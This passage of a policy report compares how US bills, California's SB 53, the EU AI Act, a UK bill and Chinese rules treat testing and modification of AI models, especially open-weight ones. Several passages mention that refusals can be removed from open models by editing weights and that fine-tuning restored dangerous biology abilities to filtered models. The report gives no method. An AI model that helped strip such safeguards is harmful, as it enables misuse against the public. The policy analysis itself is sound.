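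Cairncross also objects to regulation in general. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing its process. That might well be true of a detailed list of tests, but a duty to give a government tester access would take longer to become obsolete, because the tester could change the tests.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), which makes borderline cases hard to settle. Suppose a company plans to offer a model through its own service for six months and then publish the weights. The model would be closed when first released, but the company cannot look up whether it should offer the model for review. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complains in The Standard that the United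 States still has no predictable process set out in law, and that a voluntary scheme for closed models leaves a handful of companies with all the uncertainty.

### A testing centre that has stopped publishing

The American testing centre CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If an expert review costs $50,000, that budget would pay for 200 reviews. The centre has no permanent director. One director lasted a few days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

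Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

When government testers don't publish what they find, it harms oversight of open models more than closed ones. If they find a weakness in Claude, they can tell Anthropic privately, and Anthropic can fix it for every user. But thousands of companies and individuals run their own copies of Kimi K3, and they can act on a weakness in it only if somebody publishes the finding.

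The White House has since relied more on the companies. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. They aim to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and an independent board is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it places no legal duty on the companies and no duty at all on people who modify their models.

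### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the party to take up AI policy, though it is unclear how.

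The American AI Security Act comes closest to the mandatory review that Amodei and MacCarthy want. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to the models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

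If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, and for a closed model a missed deadline does limited damage because the NSA can finish its review while the company still controls the weights. For an open model, a review that finishes on day 61 may be too late to prevent anything. The bill's sponsors could fix this by giving the NSA longer to review open weights, though open developers would then wait longer than closed ones.

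The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. Freelancers would be most affected by how it applied the requirement for a new review after a "substantial modification". If the requirement covered only changes by the original developer, the programmers who fine-tuned Kimi K3 on software flaws could publish their version without a new review. If it covered changes by anyone, the NSA might have to examine thousands of derivatives, or it might miss its deadline for most of them, which would let them through.

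Other bills concern where a model comes from. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Nick LaLota on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the ban more broadly, as covering all Chinese-developed models. The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). But a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies.

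Two Republican committee chairmen recommended further restrictions on Chinese models on 20 November, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to prohibit Chinese models in federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

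Such a ban would be hard to apply. In their own investigation, the chairmen found that Chinese models are widespread in the American economy but difficult to track. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on a Chinese model from Moonshot. A ban on software that "relies on" Chinese models would presumably cover Cursor, and might also cover an American hobbyist's fine-tune of Qwen. Government buyers would need to know which earlier models every model was built from, but creators report this themselves and often leave it out.

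Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more restrictive bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A rule based on traits could in principle apply to someone whose small change to a powerful model gave the model one of those traits.

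A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order would work only for models on a company's own servers.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By the time they release the model, they must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they assessed those risks for each new model.

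The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the other main duties. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 are similar but allow only 72 hours to report most incidents.

California's law counts giving other people a model to modify or copy as deploying it, so Meta would have to produce the same report for published weights as for a chatbot. The law does not require the state's approval, so a developer could report honestly that a model was dangerous and then publish it, provided it followed its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's aim as gathering evidence for later policy while companies design their own safeguards.

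SB 53 also treats marginal risk in an unusual way. Developers can exclude the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's model that gives the same answers, which makes it harder to justify a release by pointing to earlier models.

Almost everyone who modifies models is exempt, because the law counts only the computing power that a developer uses itself. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may also exempt some powerful original models. A model with 320 billion weights, the size of GLM-5.3, would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach it, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they would need even more tokens.

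Congress may replace parts of these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have blocked states for three years from regulating model development. They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

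### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including those outside Europe. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that publishing a model on Hugging Face is enough to make it available in the EU. The Act applies only if there is some commercial activity, though the model itself can be free, so a person who shares a model purely as a hobby may not be covered.

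The European Commission explained in guidelines of July 2025 which models it regards as general-purpose. As a rough test, it looks for more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of training and the ability to produce language, or to make images or video from text. Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
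- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still meet the copyright policy and summary requirements. The exemption makes sense for the second duty, since a company that builds on an open model can examine the model itself, but less sense for the first, because the weights do not show how the developer trained or tested the model.

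Before the guidelines came out, De Gregorio warned that "open source" in the Act was ambiguous. If it required published training data, most well-known open-weight models would lose the exemption. If it required only published weights, capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission did not require the training data, but it took a strict view of licences. A developer does not qualify if it allows only research use, excludes companies with very many users, or charges for the model.

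Open models lose the exemption completely if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

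De Gregorio mainly objects that several of these duties suit only closed models. Guarding weights against thieves is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer cannot monitor how strangers use their copies. The Commission can make a provider withdraw a dangerous model, but that does not remove copies people have already downloaded. Only the testing duty still works, and only if the provider tests the model before release. The Act leaves those tests to the provider and does not require the Commission to approve the model.

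In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. The amendments would not change the open-source exemption for general-purpose models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Somebody who fine-tunes an open model might also count as a provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the law, but the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

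Suppose a company trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider at a third of that, or 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A freelancer who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses 6 × 8 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is 1/50,000 of the limit. On a rented chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $10, and reaching the limit would cost about $500,000.

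The number of weights cancels out when someone trains the whole model, so the test compares amounts of text. The freelancer would have to train on five trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. Modifiers often cannot find out how much computing power the original took, in which case the guidelines substitute a third of the general thresholds. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for one with systemic risk. The first figure is still nearly 7,000 times what the freelancer used.

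| Activity or legal threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals by editing weights directly | No training |
| Fine-tuning 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The biology attack on a filtered model by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| EU: modifier of the 8-billion-weight model becomes a provider | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
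| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| California: frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> |

This limit exempts almost all freelance creators and most companies that adapt models for their own use. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach it at first. Exempting the detective-fiction hobbyist is clearly right.

The computing-power threshold is harder to defend for modifiers who make a model more dangerous. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes no training, so whoever does it is exempt. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on dangerous biology, they used about 1/600 of the computing power that would have made them providers. By contrast, a library that trained the 8-billion-weight model on six trillion tokens of old newspapers would become a provider, even though the training probably wouldn't make anyone less safe.

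The test can also miss changes that accumulate. If four people in turn each add a quarter as much training as the original model had, none of them passes the limit, but the final model has had twice as much training as the original.

The best argument for the compute test is that people can apply it before they start, with one multiplication and no expert help. Testing models for dangerous abilities would catch the right ones more often, but most freelancers could not afford it. De Gregorio suggests keeping compute thresholds but adjusting them when evaluations show that a model is more or less dangerous than its size implies. That could work for original models, which are few enough to evaluate. A modifier could then check whether the parent model was on a list of dangerous models before publishing a version with the refusals removed. The EU has no such list, and its duties for systemic-risk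 models stay with the original provider unless the modifier passes the compute limit.

### British law on models made for abuse images

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, as it stood at the end of 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create sexual images of children, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, regardless of computing power. It would cover an adapter of a few megabytes that somebody trained at home in an evening for that purpose, whether or not they published it.

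A general image model is not covered merely because someone could misuse it, since its developer did not make it for that purpose. This protects the developers of ordinary open models, but the offence does little about a general model that easily produces indecent images of children. Developers need to test their models to prevent this, and British law had made testing risky because creating such an image is itself a crime. A developer who checked whether a model would produce one could commit an offence if it did.

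In November 2025 the government added a provision to the bill that lets ministers authorise testers to examine models before release without fear of prosecution. The testers could be AI developers or child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. The provision does not require testing. It will also benefit large companies first, because a pseudonymous creator can hardly apply for authorisation. A freelancer who wanted to know whether an image model was safe in this respect would have to rely on an authorised tester's results for the parent model.

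### China's rules for public services

Many of the most capable open models come from China, where the main rules apply to services rather than model weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

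The measures have no separate exemption for open models, so Z.ai and Alibaba must comply when they run public chatbots in China, even if they have published the weights. Publishing weights alone does not clearly count as offering a service, whether a company releases a model or a hobbyist uploads a derivative. If the hobbyist offered the derivative through a public website in China, the rules would apply to that website. Technical requirements from 2024 add that a service built on someone else's model must use a registered one.

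Under the same requirements, a provider must have a bank of at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from it. So that a model can't pass by refusing everything, the provider also needs at least 500 harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%. The forbidden subjects include violence, discrimination, and threats to the state and its political system.

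These tests measure refusals, which is reasonable for a chatbot whose users cannot change the weights. But people can remove an open-weight model's refusals in minutes, so the tests reveal very little about the model after release.
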